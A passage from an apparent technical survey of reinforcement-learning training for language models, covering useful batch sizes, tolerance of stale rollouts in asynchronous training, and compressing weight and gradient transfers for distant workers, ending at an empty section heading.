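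Adjusting the learning rate mattered a great deal. In a control run with 256 problems per update and the learning rate left at 10⁻⁶, the model needed 100 updates instead of the 60 it needed with the adjusted rate. That was only a sixth fewer updates than the run with half the batch, and it took 42 percent longer on the same chips. This sensitivity to the learning rate also casts some doubt on the 60 percent penalty at the largest batches, because Li and colleagues changed only the learning rate and set it by formula instead of searching for the best value. They acknowledge that better settings might have kept the larger batches efficient.

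The gradients suggest that the limit is at least partly real. A batch's gradient is the true gradient plus random noise. Doubling the batch shrinks the gradient's length to 0.707 (1/√2) of its previous value if nearly all of it is noise, but barely changes the length if there is little noise. From 64 to 1,024 problems, the length scaled with batch size to the power −0.468, close to the −0.5 expected from pure noise. From 2,048 to 4,096 problems, it fell only to 0.823 of its previous value.

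If signal and noise are independent, the 0.823 implies that they were equally strong at about 3,700 problems, or 30,000 rollouts, per update. Under the same assumption, the exponent for the smaller batches should be −0.46, which is very close to the measured one. Batches far above 30,000 rollouts would then improve the direction of each update only a little. This is a rough calculation from median values, and noise-based estimates turned out much too low in pretraining, so the real limit could be higher.

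Li and colleagues also ran a sweep with PPO, using an internal Tencent model with 3 billion active parameters and 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Learning per rollout was about the same for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts and worse at 4,096. The useful range therefore ended at 2,048, a quarter of the 8,192 reached with GRPO. The last doubling of the batch shrank the gradient only to 0.905 of its previous length, a more abrupt change than the simple signal-and-noise calculation can explain. The cause of the lower limit is unclear because the model, the problems and the method all differed from the GRPO runs, but the limit of 8,192 evidently does not apply to all reinforcement learning.

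### Adding chips beyond the limit

A developer with a pool of chips would add machines as the batch grew, but Li and colleagues did not. So the number of updates matters more to this developer than the hours in the table. That number kept falling at the largest batches, from 15 to 12 and then to 6.

If four times the chips can generate and process rollouts four times as fast, the run with 4,096 problems per update would take 1.6 × 8.4/4, or about 3.4 hours, compared with 8.4 hours for 1,024 problems on the original chips. It would be 2.5 times as fast and use 60 percent more chip-hours. Doubling the chips and the batch would also use 60 percent more chip-hours, but would be only 1.25 times as fast. The fourfold increase might suit someone with idle machines, but probably not someone renting chips by the hour.

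The sweep shows roughly where each rollout begins to lose value. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates. If the minimum were 6, the lowest number in the sweep, the critical batch size would be 16,384 rollouts, where the run needed 12. But the number of updates was still halving when the sweep ended, so the true minimum may be lower, which would make the critical batch size larger.

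The figures are also coarse, because the runs' shared evaluations were about 41,000 rollouts apart. Several runs can therefore share the figure of 122,880 without having learned at exactly the same speed. The run with 256 problems was still slightly below the target at that point. Li and colleagues estimate that it needed between 0.50 and 0.67 times as many updates as the run with 128 problems, where a perfect trade would give 0.50. The run with 2,048 problems had reached 79.6 percent by its twelfth update and may have passed the 77 percent target well before then, in which case its penalty was smaller than 60 percent.

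None of these runs needed more than 200 updates to reach the target, while developers may train for a thousand or more. In a run of six updates, every rollout could come from the starting weights without exceeding the staleness allowance of eight updates from the previous section. The limit on useful batch size may also change during training. In pretraining, the critical batch size rises early in the run, so Merrill and colleagues started with small batches and enlarged them. Their model with 1 billion parameters needed 43 percent fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly better loss. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, a long run could use more machines later than a short experiment would suggest.

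### A limit that depends on the learning rate

A group at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Toronto found that increasing the batch size reduced the gain per rollout even at smaller sizes. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on batches of 512 to 8,192 rollouts, using the same square-root rule. In most of their runs, the trainer split each batch into eight parts and made eight updates before it received new rollouts, a common way to get more out of compute-intensive rollouts. They model how many more rollouts a run needs with larger batches, using a formula of the same form as that of McCandlish and colleagues. The critical batch size, at which a run needs twice as many rollouts as with very small batches, was about 9,300 rollouts at their lowest learning rate, 4,000 at five times that rate, and 1,900 at ten times.

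They attribute this to the length of the steps. A gradient gives the best direction only at the current weights. That direction changes as the weights move, but a long step keeps going in the old one. Under the square-root rule, a larger batch takes fewer and longer steps, so it loses more progress this way, especially at a high learning rate. Larger batches could still have made the gradient more accurate in these runs, since the batches used for each update were at least 60 times too small to average out the noise. More rollouts per update may therefore stop helping either because the gradient is already accurate enough or because the steps have become too long.

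The large batches also fell behind when the trainer made only one update per batch, as at Tencent. Training with batches of 4,096 rollouts took about 20 to 45 percent more rollouts to reach 15 percent accuracy than training with batches of 512. On average, the two learning curves were about two percentage points apart. The Tencent group counted curves as matching if they stayed within one point of a common average, so two matching curves could be nearly that far apart. The one-for-one trade may therefore be somewhat less exact than the table suggests, but the model in these runs had only a twentieth as many parameters as Tencent's. In a single comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, with eight updates per batch, the larger batch again needed more rollouts, twice as many as the smaller one.

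Training was more stable with large batches. The experiments used clipping, as most systems do, which ignores tokens whose probability has already changed too much since the rollout. Even so, several runs with batches of 512 broke down after roughly 80,000 rollouts or more, while the runs with batches of 4,096 at the learning rates set by the rule lasted through the whole budget of 98,304 rollouts.

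Li, Quan and colleagues therefore tried starting with 512 rollouts per update and switching to 4,096 or 8,192 after a quarter of the run. The result was close to that of the best fixed batch size, although three quarters of the rollouts came from large batches. A developer with a pool could use the same schedule and add most of the machines after the first part of the run.

### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

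Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget of rollouts. Their experiments took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They write the budget as

C = Bp × n × M

where Bp is the number of problems per update, n the number of rollouts per problem, and M the number of updates. Bp and n are parallel compute and M is sequential compute. With a budget of one million rollouts and 32 problems per update, for example, a developer can have 8 rollouts per problem and about 3,900 updates, or 512 rollouts per problem and 61 updates.

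They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60 percent of the time. The hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. They varied Bp from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, with at most 65,536 rollouts per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard one. For each n, they plotted the score on held-out problems against the total number of rollouts, then looked for the n with the highest score at each total. They also compared learning-rate rules at 8,192 rollouts per update. The square-root rule worked best, as it had at Tencent. Training was slower with a fixed rate and unstable with a rate proportional to the batch size.

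With small budgets, few rollouts per problem worked best. Those runs improved quickly but then levelled off, and runs with more rollouts overtook them. On the easy set, with 32 problems per update, the best number of rollouts per problem rose to 512 as the budget grew, and going up to 2,048 brought no further gain at any budget tested. On the hard set, the best number also rose but levelled off sooner, and 512 gave a lower final score.

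The best setting on the easy set was 16,384 rollouts per update (32 × 512). In the Tencent study, this was the first batch size at which rollouts were less effective. The efficient limit for mathematics problems was thus on the order of 10,000 rollouts per update in both studies, though they used different tests and the close match is probably a coincidence.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that parallel and sequential compute are not interchangeable. Runs with few rollouts per problem levelled off below the scores of runs with larger groups, even when given more updates. On the hard set, very large groups used up the compute budget before the model had received enough updates. Many of the extra rollouts went to problems the model still could not solve, while more updates would have let it build on those it was beginning to solve. In a longer online account, Cheng and colleagues say that hard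 problems require a "critical mass of sequential updates".

This is compatible with the one-for-one trade at Tencent, because Li and colleagues measured how fast a model reached a given score early in training, whereas Cheng and colleagues followed many runs until they levelled off. Two batch sizes can reach 77 percent after the same number of rollouts and still end at different levels. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports that larger batches raise the final level.

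A fixed budget of rollouts is also an awkward test for pooled computing, because someone with a large pool is likely to run short of time before running short of rollouts. A run with 1,024 rollouts per problem might match the score of a run with 512 in fewer updates, but that would not count as an improvement in this analysis if it used more rollouts in total. The limit of 512 therefore applies to efficiency, and the limit for speed could be higher. Cheng and colleagues also did not test extremely large batches with many problems and many rollouts for each, which a large pool would probably use.

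The best number of rollouts per problem (n) also depends on the supply of problems. When the training set was cut from 6,000 problems to 500, the best n stopped rising at 256. With 512 rollouts per problem, the model overfitted and its score on held-out problems fell. The limit also depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, held-out scores on easy problems had stopped rising or begun to fall at n = 128. A developer who wants to keep a larger pool of chips busy will often need more problems.

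### Why more rollouts per problem help

In theory, a model that trains on only one problem should use small groups and many updates. Cheng and colleagues give a bound for this case. After t updates with n rollouts each, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward is at most of the order

A/(n t) + B/t

where A and B are constants and B is much smaller than A. The first term comes from noise and depends only on the total number of rollouts. The second depends only on the number of updates. Suppose A = 100, B = 1 and the budget is 10,000 rollouts. With 10 rollouts in each of 1,000 updates, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. With 1,000 rollouts in each of 10 updates, it is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, ten times as large.

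Cheng and colleagues argue that the experiments came out the other way because problems interfere with each other. An update that helps the model with one problem can make it worse at another. They compared success rates on the training problems after runs with 8 and 128 rollouts per problem and equal total budgets. On the easy set, after the runs with 8, the model solved many problems nearly every time but others almost never, although it had initially solved each of them at least 30 percent of the time. With 128, progress was more even. On the hard set, the runs with 128 left fewer problems completely unsolved.

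This pattern fits interference but doesn't prove that it is why larger groups do better. Another possible cause is that a larger group gives GRPO a more accurate baseline. Cheng and colleagues tested this by generating 256 rollouts per problem to compute the baseline, then training on a random 64 of them. The model did about as well as with only 64 rollouts per problem, and worse than when it trained on all 256. A better baseline therefore explains little of the gain. They attribute the gain to wider exploration, since a larger group is more likely to contain a rare good solution. But training on all 256 also averages the gradient over four times as many rollouts, so the test can't separate the two effects.

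Part of the benefit on hard problems probably comes from wasting fewer groups. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, about 60 percent of groups of 8 contain no success, compared with less than 2 percent of groups of 64. Cheng and colleagues did not discard uniform groups in their main runs, so small groups were at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues at Tencent, who did discard them, found similar learning curves for groups of 8 and 16 with the same total number of rollouts per update. At least over that narrow range, it made little difference whether the rollouts came from more problems or larger groups.

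The kind of improvement also depended on difficulty. Larger groups mainly raised the share of easy problems that the model solved in all four attempts, and the share of hard problems that it solved at least once in four. Cheng and colleagues also tried problems that the original model had failed 128 times in a row. With groups larger than 64, the model solved more of these at least once but fewer reliably. A large pool can therefore help a model find its first solutions to very hard problems, but the model may need further training to solve them consistently.

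### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems that the model answers in one response. A longer task may justify larger batches, because a single reward at the end has to serve for many more actions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express the effect through a noise scale ν. The gradient from a batch of B rollouts matches the direction of the true gradient (measured by the cosine of the angle between them) to a degree of about

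c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the best match that the method can achieve with unlimited rollouts. A batch equal to ν gets 71 percent of the way to that ceiling, and a batch four times as large gets 89 percent. With one reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the upper bound on ν grows in proportion to the number of actions, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink.

Wei and colleagues measured ν for small neural networks controlling simulated machines. When they lengthened the task from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale for GRPO rose from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot and from 13 to 533 for a pendulum. The useful batch size grew nearly in proportion to task length. If language models behave the same way on long tasks, the limit could be far above 8,192 rollouts, but they measured the noise only on the simulated machines.

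Their experiments with language models give weaker support. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on computer terminal tasks lasting up to 64 turns, using batches of 128, 512 and 2,048 rollouts and 200 updates for each size. PPO, which uses a second model called a critic, beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at the two smaller sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. On math problems answered in a single response, GRPO had caught up with the same versions of PPO by 256 or 1,024 rollouts. GRPO seems to need larger batches on the longer tasks, although the two experiments also used different models and each terminal setting was run only once. Since 2,048 was the largest batch tested, the results don't establish an upper limit on useful batch size for agents.

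In the mathematics runs, GRPO reached its best average score with 1,024 rollouts per update. Batches of 4,096 did no better, although the model received the same number of updates and four times as many rollouts. The learning rate may explain this early limit, because it was 10⁻⁶ at every batch size, and a fixed rate held back the larger batch in Tencent's experiments.

A critic can also replace some rollouts. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO did as well as PPO and used 18 to 29 percent less computation. Generation accounted for about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU-hours, so a developer with plenty of rollout machines has less reason to train a critic. Training a critic may reduce the size of the pool a developer needs.

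Gains levelled off early in one test outside mathematics and programming. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to detect posts and accounts that break its rules. They measured the share of violations a model caught when 90 percent of its flags were correct. On one task, this share rose from 0.18 with a batch of 128 to 0.81 with 1,024, and was 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096. Their training sets often had only a few hundred examples, so a shortage of varied data may have contributed to the levelling off, as it did in the runs with 500 mathematics problems.

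All these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion active parameters. In pretraining, model size hardly affects the critical batch size, but these sweeps can't show whether the same is true of reinforcement learning, because the problems and training methods changed along with the models. The largest estimates in the previous section, for a model with 320 billion active parameters, rest on the assumption that it would learn efficiently from the same 8,192 rollouts per update as a model with 3 billion.

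## Experiments on delayed and compressed weight updates

A rollout worker far from the trainer generates text with out-of-date weights and has to download new ones over a slow connection. The estimate of how many chips rollouts can keep busy allowed for a delay of up to eight updates, but assumed that workers could download the weights. Several groups have tested how much delay training can tolerate and how far the downloads can be shrunk, mostly with models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

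### Why old rollouts mislead the trainer

The gradient in reinforcement learning is an average over the rollouts that the current policy would produce. Rollouts from an older policy contain different approaches in the wrong proportions. For example, an old policy might try algebra on half of its attempts at a problem and geometry on the other half, while the current policy would try algebra 80 percent of the time. A batch of 100 old rollouts then has 50 of each instead of 80 and 20. The trainer can correct this by weighting each rollout by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each algebra rollout then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each geometry rollout 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, so the 50 of each count as 80 and 20.

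Real rollouts have thousands of tokens, and the exact ratio for a rollout is the product of all its tokens' ratios. If every token's ratio were 1.001, the product over 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000, and a few rollouts would dominate the batch. Most systems therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This keeps the weights manageable but leaves some of the bias, because it ignores how likely the current policy was to write the text before that token.

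PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio, often at 20 percent either side of 1. Once training has raised the probability of a token from a successful rollout more than 20 percent above its value at generation, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Clipping is meant to stop the policy from moving too far based on one batch.

With stale rollouts, clipping measures that movement from the old policy that generated them, not from the current policy. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 10 percent and the current policy gives it 15 percent, the ratio is already 1.5 before the new update. If the rollout succeeded, the trainer ignores the token. If the rollout failed, the token still counts in full, and the update pushes its probability back down toward the old value, so the policy can lose some of what it learned since the rollout was generated.

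Fu and colleagues use a "decoupled" objective to avoid this in AReaL. It splits the ratio into two factors:

p(now)/p(old) = p(recent)/p(old) × p(now)/p(recent)

Here p(old) is the token's probability under the weights that generated it, p(recent) is its probability just before the current training step, and p(now) is its probability under the weights that are changing during the step. The first factor corrects the mix of rollouts, and the trainer clips only the second. In the example, the first factor is 1.5 and the second starts at 1, so a token from a successful rollout keeps contributing until its probability reaches 18 percent. Computing p(recent) requires an extra forward pass over each batch, which by the earlier accounting adds about a third to the trainer's arithmetic.

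The same correction works when a worker loads new weights in the middle of a rollout. Fu and colleagues prove that a rollout generated by several versions of the model in turn is equivalent to one generated by a single composite policy, so every token still has a well-defined p(old).

### How much delay AReaL tolerated

To test the objective, Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 250 steps with various staleness limits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems from the 2024 AIME and on MATH 500, an easier set.

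| Staleness limit | AIME, ordinary clipping | AIME, decoupled | MATH 500, ordinary clipping | MATH 500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no delay) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With ordinary clipping, a limit of four or more lowered the score on the AIME problems by at least six points. The score was lowest at four, not sixteen, which suggests that uncorrected runs break down erratically instead of getting steadily worse. With the decoupled objective, the score fell by one point at a limit of eight, three at sixteen and five with no limit. The correction evidently weakens as the two policies drift apart, and scores fall first on the harder test.

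A staleness limit of one roughly doubled the number of tokens the system could train on per second, and a limit of two raised it to about 2.8 times the original rate. Raising the limit to eight added only a few percent more. The system ran on a single cluster with fast links, where the limit only had to allow for uneven rollout lengths. Distant workers would benefit more from a higher limit because downloads and uploads also take time.

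Larger models did as well as in synchronous training, with limits of eight for mathematics and four for programming. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 on the AIME problems after 25 hours, compared with 63.0 after 58 hours of synchronous training on the same hardware. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 on a programming test after 31 hours, compared with 61.2 after 51. However, the 32-billion-parameter run had only 60 training steps, which left little time for instability to develop.

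A step in AReaL also contains several gradient updates, because the trainer divides each batch into smaller ones. AReaL measures staleness in whole steps, so a limit of eight steps may mean a few dozen gradient updates. This makes staleness figures from different systems hard to compare.

### Runs that collapse, and ways to prevent it

In longer runs, stale rollouts can make training collapse rather than just slow it. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with standard GRPO and fixed delays. Training was stable without a delay. With rollouts 8 updates old, reward and accuracy suddenly collapsed after about 220 updates and never recovered. With delays of 16 and 32 updates, the collapse came after about 150 and 130 updates, respectively.

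A change in the gradients preceded the collapse. In synchronous training, each gradient is nearly perpendicular to the previous one, so the cosine of the angle between them stays close to zero. With stale rollouts, the cosine grew large and erratic. At a delay of 8, it jumped at about update 180, roughly 40 updates before the collapse, and at a delay of 16, it had begun to rise by update 80. One way to picture the cause is as late feedback. The trainer corrects a fault, but the next batches were generated before the correction and still contain the fault, so the trainer corrects it again and overshoots.

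Gradient alignment control (GAC) limits this repetition by comparing each new gradient with the previous one. If their cosine similarity is below a lower threshold, the trainer applies the update as usual. If it is above an upper threshold, the trainer skips the update. In between, the trainer shrinks only the part of the gradient that points along the previous one. With a lower threshold of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, for example, it would cut that part to a quarter of its size.

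Xu and colleagues compared average scores on seven mathematics tests, with every rollout 16 updates old except in the first column.

| Model | No delay | Standard GRPO | Better of two earlier remedies | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

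GAC recovered nearly everything lost to the delay, and training rewards also stayed stable at a delay of 32. Training recovered when GAC removed the alignment, which is fair evidence that alignment helps cause the collapse rather than merely accompanying it. The comparison included two earlier remedies that adjust the clipping, M2PO and BAPO, but not AReaL's decoupled objective, so it is unclear how much GAC would add to that objective.

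If a delay of 16 is safe, the maximum number of rollout chips in the main example doubles from 16,400 to 32,800. If a delay of 32 is safe, the maximum would be about 65,500. However, the evidence that training tolerates such delays comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters that answer mathematics problems in one response, and a pool would need the longer delay most for long agent tasks.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, worked on such tasks. They point out that GRPO adds to the delay because it can't compute advantages until the slowest rollout in a group has finished, and the others grow stale in the queue. In a pool of mixed machines, one slow computer could hold up seven fast ones. Their method, SAO, generates a single rollout per problem and uses a critic as the baseline, as PPO does. Each rollout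 can go to the trainer as soon as it is complete.

SAO also treats stale tokens more strictly than ordinary clipping, which keeps some tokens however far their probability has moved, such as the token in the failed rollout above. SAO drops every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs and 0.2 to 4 in the programming runs. It takes p(old) from the worker's record of the rollout, so the trainer doesn't need the extra forward pass.

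They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters, which solved mathematics problems using a Python tool. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while SAO trained stably for about a thousand. The stricter masking accounts for most of the difference. On the 2025 AIME problems, standard GRPO scored 84.2 percent before it collapsed, GRPO with the stricter masking scored 93.5 percent, and SAO scored 97.3 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the model's score rose from 23.0 percent to 27.0 percent with masked GRPO and to 29.8 percent with SAO. SAO was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

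Training was stable under ordinary asynchronous conditions, but Hou and colleagues do not give the age of the rollouts, so the results don't establish how many updates late a distant worker's rollouts could arrive without destabilizing training. The critic also adds work for the trainer, which updated it twice for every policy update.

### Finishing a rollout on the weights that began it

AReaL's workers switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout. *DORA*, from the Chinese company Meituan, argues against this. An advantage is supposed to measure how well a token turned out when one particular policy wrote the rest of the rollout. If a newer version takes over partway through, the outcome depends partly on that version, and the usual formulas credit the wrong policy. Meituan's system therefore keeps each rollout on the version that started it and runs several versions side by side in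 the cluster. The paper acknowledges a drawback, which is that the end of a long rollout comes from older weights than it would with a switch.

The training test ran for 100 steps on Qwen2.5-32B. Results with the delay limited to one or three versions were both close to those of synchronous training, but the model learned somewhat more slowly with a limit of three. In the settings Meituan lists, the trainer makes 16 gradient updates per version, so a delay of three versions may correspond to as many as 48 updates.

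Meituan also examined 365,000 responses for signs that staleness lowered their quality. Among problems of similar difficulty, the success rates of rollouts from the current version and those one version old differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The overall gap was larger, at 58.9 percent against 55.6 percent, largely because hard problems take longer to answer, so their rollouts are more often stale by the time they finish. Slightly old weights therefore solve problems about as well as new ones. This is little evidence about whether the gradient is biased, since bias can arise even when the success rates are equal.

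The same data show that a trainer that accepts only the first rollouts to arrive would lose a disproportionate share of the more useful ones. Problems that the model solved in 4 to 11 of 16 attempts had about four times the reward variance of those it nearly always solved, so GRPO learns more from them, but their responses were around 30 percent longer and so take longer to generate.

Keeping one version of the weights per rollout would suit distant machines, because a worker could download new weights in the background and use them for its next problem. Other parts of the system would be harder to move out of a data center. For example, the system balances load by transferring unfinished rollouts between workers along with their key-value caches, which can amount to tens of gigabytes. Meituan has used the system on 4,096 accelerators to train a model of about 500 billion parameters. On agent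 tasks, rollouts were up to 6.2 times as fast as in synchronous training. Meituan published speed comparisons at that scale, but no comparisons of how well the model learned with different delays.

### Sending only the weights that changed

A slow download of new weights uses up the staleness allowance. When the company Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 with distant workers, sending out 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. In the main example, at the ceiling of 16,400 chips, the trainer completes an update every 125 seconds, and generation alone takes up the full allowance of eight updates. A 14-minute download would add a delay of almost seven more updates.

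Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that nearly all of this traffic is redundant. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and compared the weights before and after each update, in the form that the workers use. About 99 percent were bit-for-bit identical.

Rounding can keep small weight changes from reaching the workers. The trainer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, while workers use 16-bit copies in a format called BF16. BF16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between values widens as the weights get larger. A change to a weight w usually doesn't alter the workers' copy unless it exceeds about |w|/256, roughly half the gap.

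A weight of 0.01 is a typical size for these models. BF16 values near 0.01 are 0.000061 apart, and the weight rounds to 0.0100098. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so an update moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000003, however large the gradient is. After one upward update the trainer holds 0.010003, which still rounds to 0.0100098. The threshold |w|/256 is 0.000039, or 13 updates, but this weight would need 14 upward updates or 7 downward ones before its rounded value changed.

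If each weight of this size moved steadily in one direction, it would cross a rounding boundary about once every 20 updates, so about 5 percent of these weights would change in each update. The measured share is closer to 1 percent, partly because successive gradients often move a weight in opposite directions.

PULSESync, the method that Miahi and Belilovsky built on this, sends the positions and new values of the weights whose rounded versions have changed. The worker overwrites those and keeps the rest. Changes too small to alter a rounded value accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit copy until their total is large enough to do so. The worker ends up with exactly the weights it would have had from a full download, so the method can make learning faster but can't otherwise affect it.

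For a 7-billion-parameter model, the transfer shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate the bandwidth needed by a system that computes for 50 seconds between transfers. To keep its chips busy 90 percent of the time, each transfer can take at most 5.6 seconds. Sending the full weights in that time requires 20 gigabits per second, the speed of a data center link. Sending only the changes requires 0.2 gigabits per second, which a good office connection can provide.

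The saving depends on the learning rate. With the default compression, it averaged 79-fold at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁶, it was about 130-fold in a live test over the public internet. In that test, volunteers' machines generated rollouts for a trainer with a single GPU. The connection carried about 400 megabits per second, so the average patch of 108 megabytes took around 2 seconds to send, while the full weights would have taken nearly 5 minutes. The models improved by about 50 percentage points on held-out mathematics and programming problems.

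A worker that drops out for a while can resume without downloading all the weights again. After eight updates, more than 98 percent of the weights still looked the same, and that share changed little when the rollouts were up to 31 updates old.

The calculation above is strict because it assumes that chips sit idle during a transfer. Scaled up to the main example, with 32 billion parameters, 64 gigabytes of weights and an update every 600 seconds, it implies that a worker would need about 7.7 gigabits per second for full transfers and 0.08 for transfers compressed a hundredfold. At the ceiling, with an update every 125 seconds, the worker would need 37 and 0.37 gigabits per second. Many scattered machines could manage the compressed transfers, but most could not manage the full ones.

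### Other models and other kinds of training

Miahi and Belilovsky measured models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 8 to 671 billion parameters and found that at least 98 percent of the BF16 weights stayed the same from the first update on. In the largest model, the share soon exceeded 99.5 percent. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model in five ways, including with asynchronous rollouts and on agent tasks, and each time between 99.3 and 99.4 percent of the weights stayed the same. Their compressed updates were 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights. Over 500 training steps, the rewards were nearly indistinguishable from those with full transfers. They list Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, as another system of around a terabyte that sends sparse updates.

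The data also support the rounding explanation. In the trainer's 32-bit copy, more than 99 percent of the weights changed at each update. The share was 2.4 percent in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and only 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format. The changes were spread across the model. About 94 percent of the weight matrices contained at least one changed value, and in the mixture-of-experts model nearly all experts changed at every one of ten updates. A system therefore can't save much by skipping whole matrices or experts.

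LoRA is a less resource-intensive kind of training that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training*, point out that lossless patches save little with LoRA because changes to an adapter are dense. The rounding rule may explain this density. Their learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times that of the PULSE measurements, and at that rate a single update changes the rounded value of any weight smaller than about 0.08.

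The LoRA adapter for the 1.7-billion-parameter model is 139.5 megabytes, as large as the patch for a full 7-billion-parameter model. LoRA therefore loses much of its advantage in traffic when full training uses sparse patches. Sending the adapter at 62.5 megabits per second takes 18 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds of computation per update.

One solution is to send compressed gradients and have every worker carry out the optimizer's step itself. The trainer keeps whatever the compression left out and adds it to the next gradient. It also applies the compressed gradient to its own weights, so its weights and the workers' stay identical as long as each worker applies every message in order. In the smallest version tested on logic puzzles, the messages were 1.6 percent of the adapter's size. The model solved 81.6 percent of the puzzles at least once in four attempts, compared with 83.2 percent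 with full transfers, and its average accuracy was 45.7 percent, compared with 48.6 percent. On slow links, training ran up to 2.2 times as fast.

Unlike the sparse patches, this compression changes what the model learns, and the tests cover only models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It also does not address staleness. Much of the work concerns distillation from a larger model on the student's own rollouts. In those experiments, the student became noticeably worse when the workers received new weights only every few updates, so some training methods may tolerate much less delay than GRPO with a correction.

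### Spreading out the gradient stage

In the setups described so far, the trainer runs at one site. Splitting it across several sites by data parallelism would require exchanging gradients at every update. Sparse patches don't help with that exchange because the gradients themselves are not sparse. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the individual gradient values were nonzero, even though only 1 percent of the rounded weights changed.

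DiLoCo, a 2023 method for pretraining over slow links, reduces how often the sites communicate. Each trainer starts from the same weights and makes H local updates on its own data. It then subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The trainers average these differences, known as pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. With H = 8, the sites exchange data once every eight local updates.

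PULSELoCo applies the rounding test to the pseudo-gradients. A trainer sends only the values large enough to change the BF16 version of a weight. It saves the others and adds them to its next pseudo-gradient, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. In the tests, trainers sent 3.6 to 5.2 percent of the values each round. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sends 1.77 gigabytes per round, compared with 30.5 gigabytes under DiLoCo. Ordinary data parallelism would need about 138 times as much traffic as PULSELoCo over the eight updates in a round. With 50 seconds of computation between exchanges, 90 percent utilization requires a link of about 2.6 gigabits per second, compared with 44 under DiLoCo.

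Miahi and Belilovsky compared the methods on four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the MATH set of competition problems and three runs per method. DiLoCo came close to ordinary data parallelism for most of the models. PULSELoCo sometimes improved more slowly at first, while small changes were still accumulating, but by the end it matched DiLoCo to within the variation between runs. The trainers were four GPUs in the same server, and the savings were calculated by counting the bytes they would have sent. No one has yet shown in this setting that trainers at separate sites reach the calculated speeds.

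Staleness limits the number of local updates much more tightly than it does in pretraining. During a round, all the rollout workers use the last shared weights while each trainer's own weights drift from them. The longest stable rounds had eight local updates for the Qwen models and four for the Llama model, which became unstable with more.

Distant trainers and distant workers therefore seem to use up the same allowance for stale rollouts. By the last local update of an eight-update round, even a rollout generated instantly would be seven updates old, close to the limit of eight in the main example. Slow generation and slow downloads would add to its age. A developer who spreads out the gradient stage may therefore have to accept shorter rollouts or fewer rollout workers.

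Many developers with a large pool could avoid the choice, because even in the largest case calculated earlier, the trainer has only about 21,000 chips, a small fraction of a large data center. Distributing the gradient stage would matter mainly to groups of volunteers or small organizations without a large data center.

### Large batches and small updates

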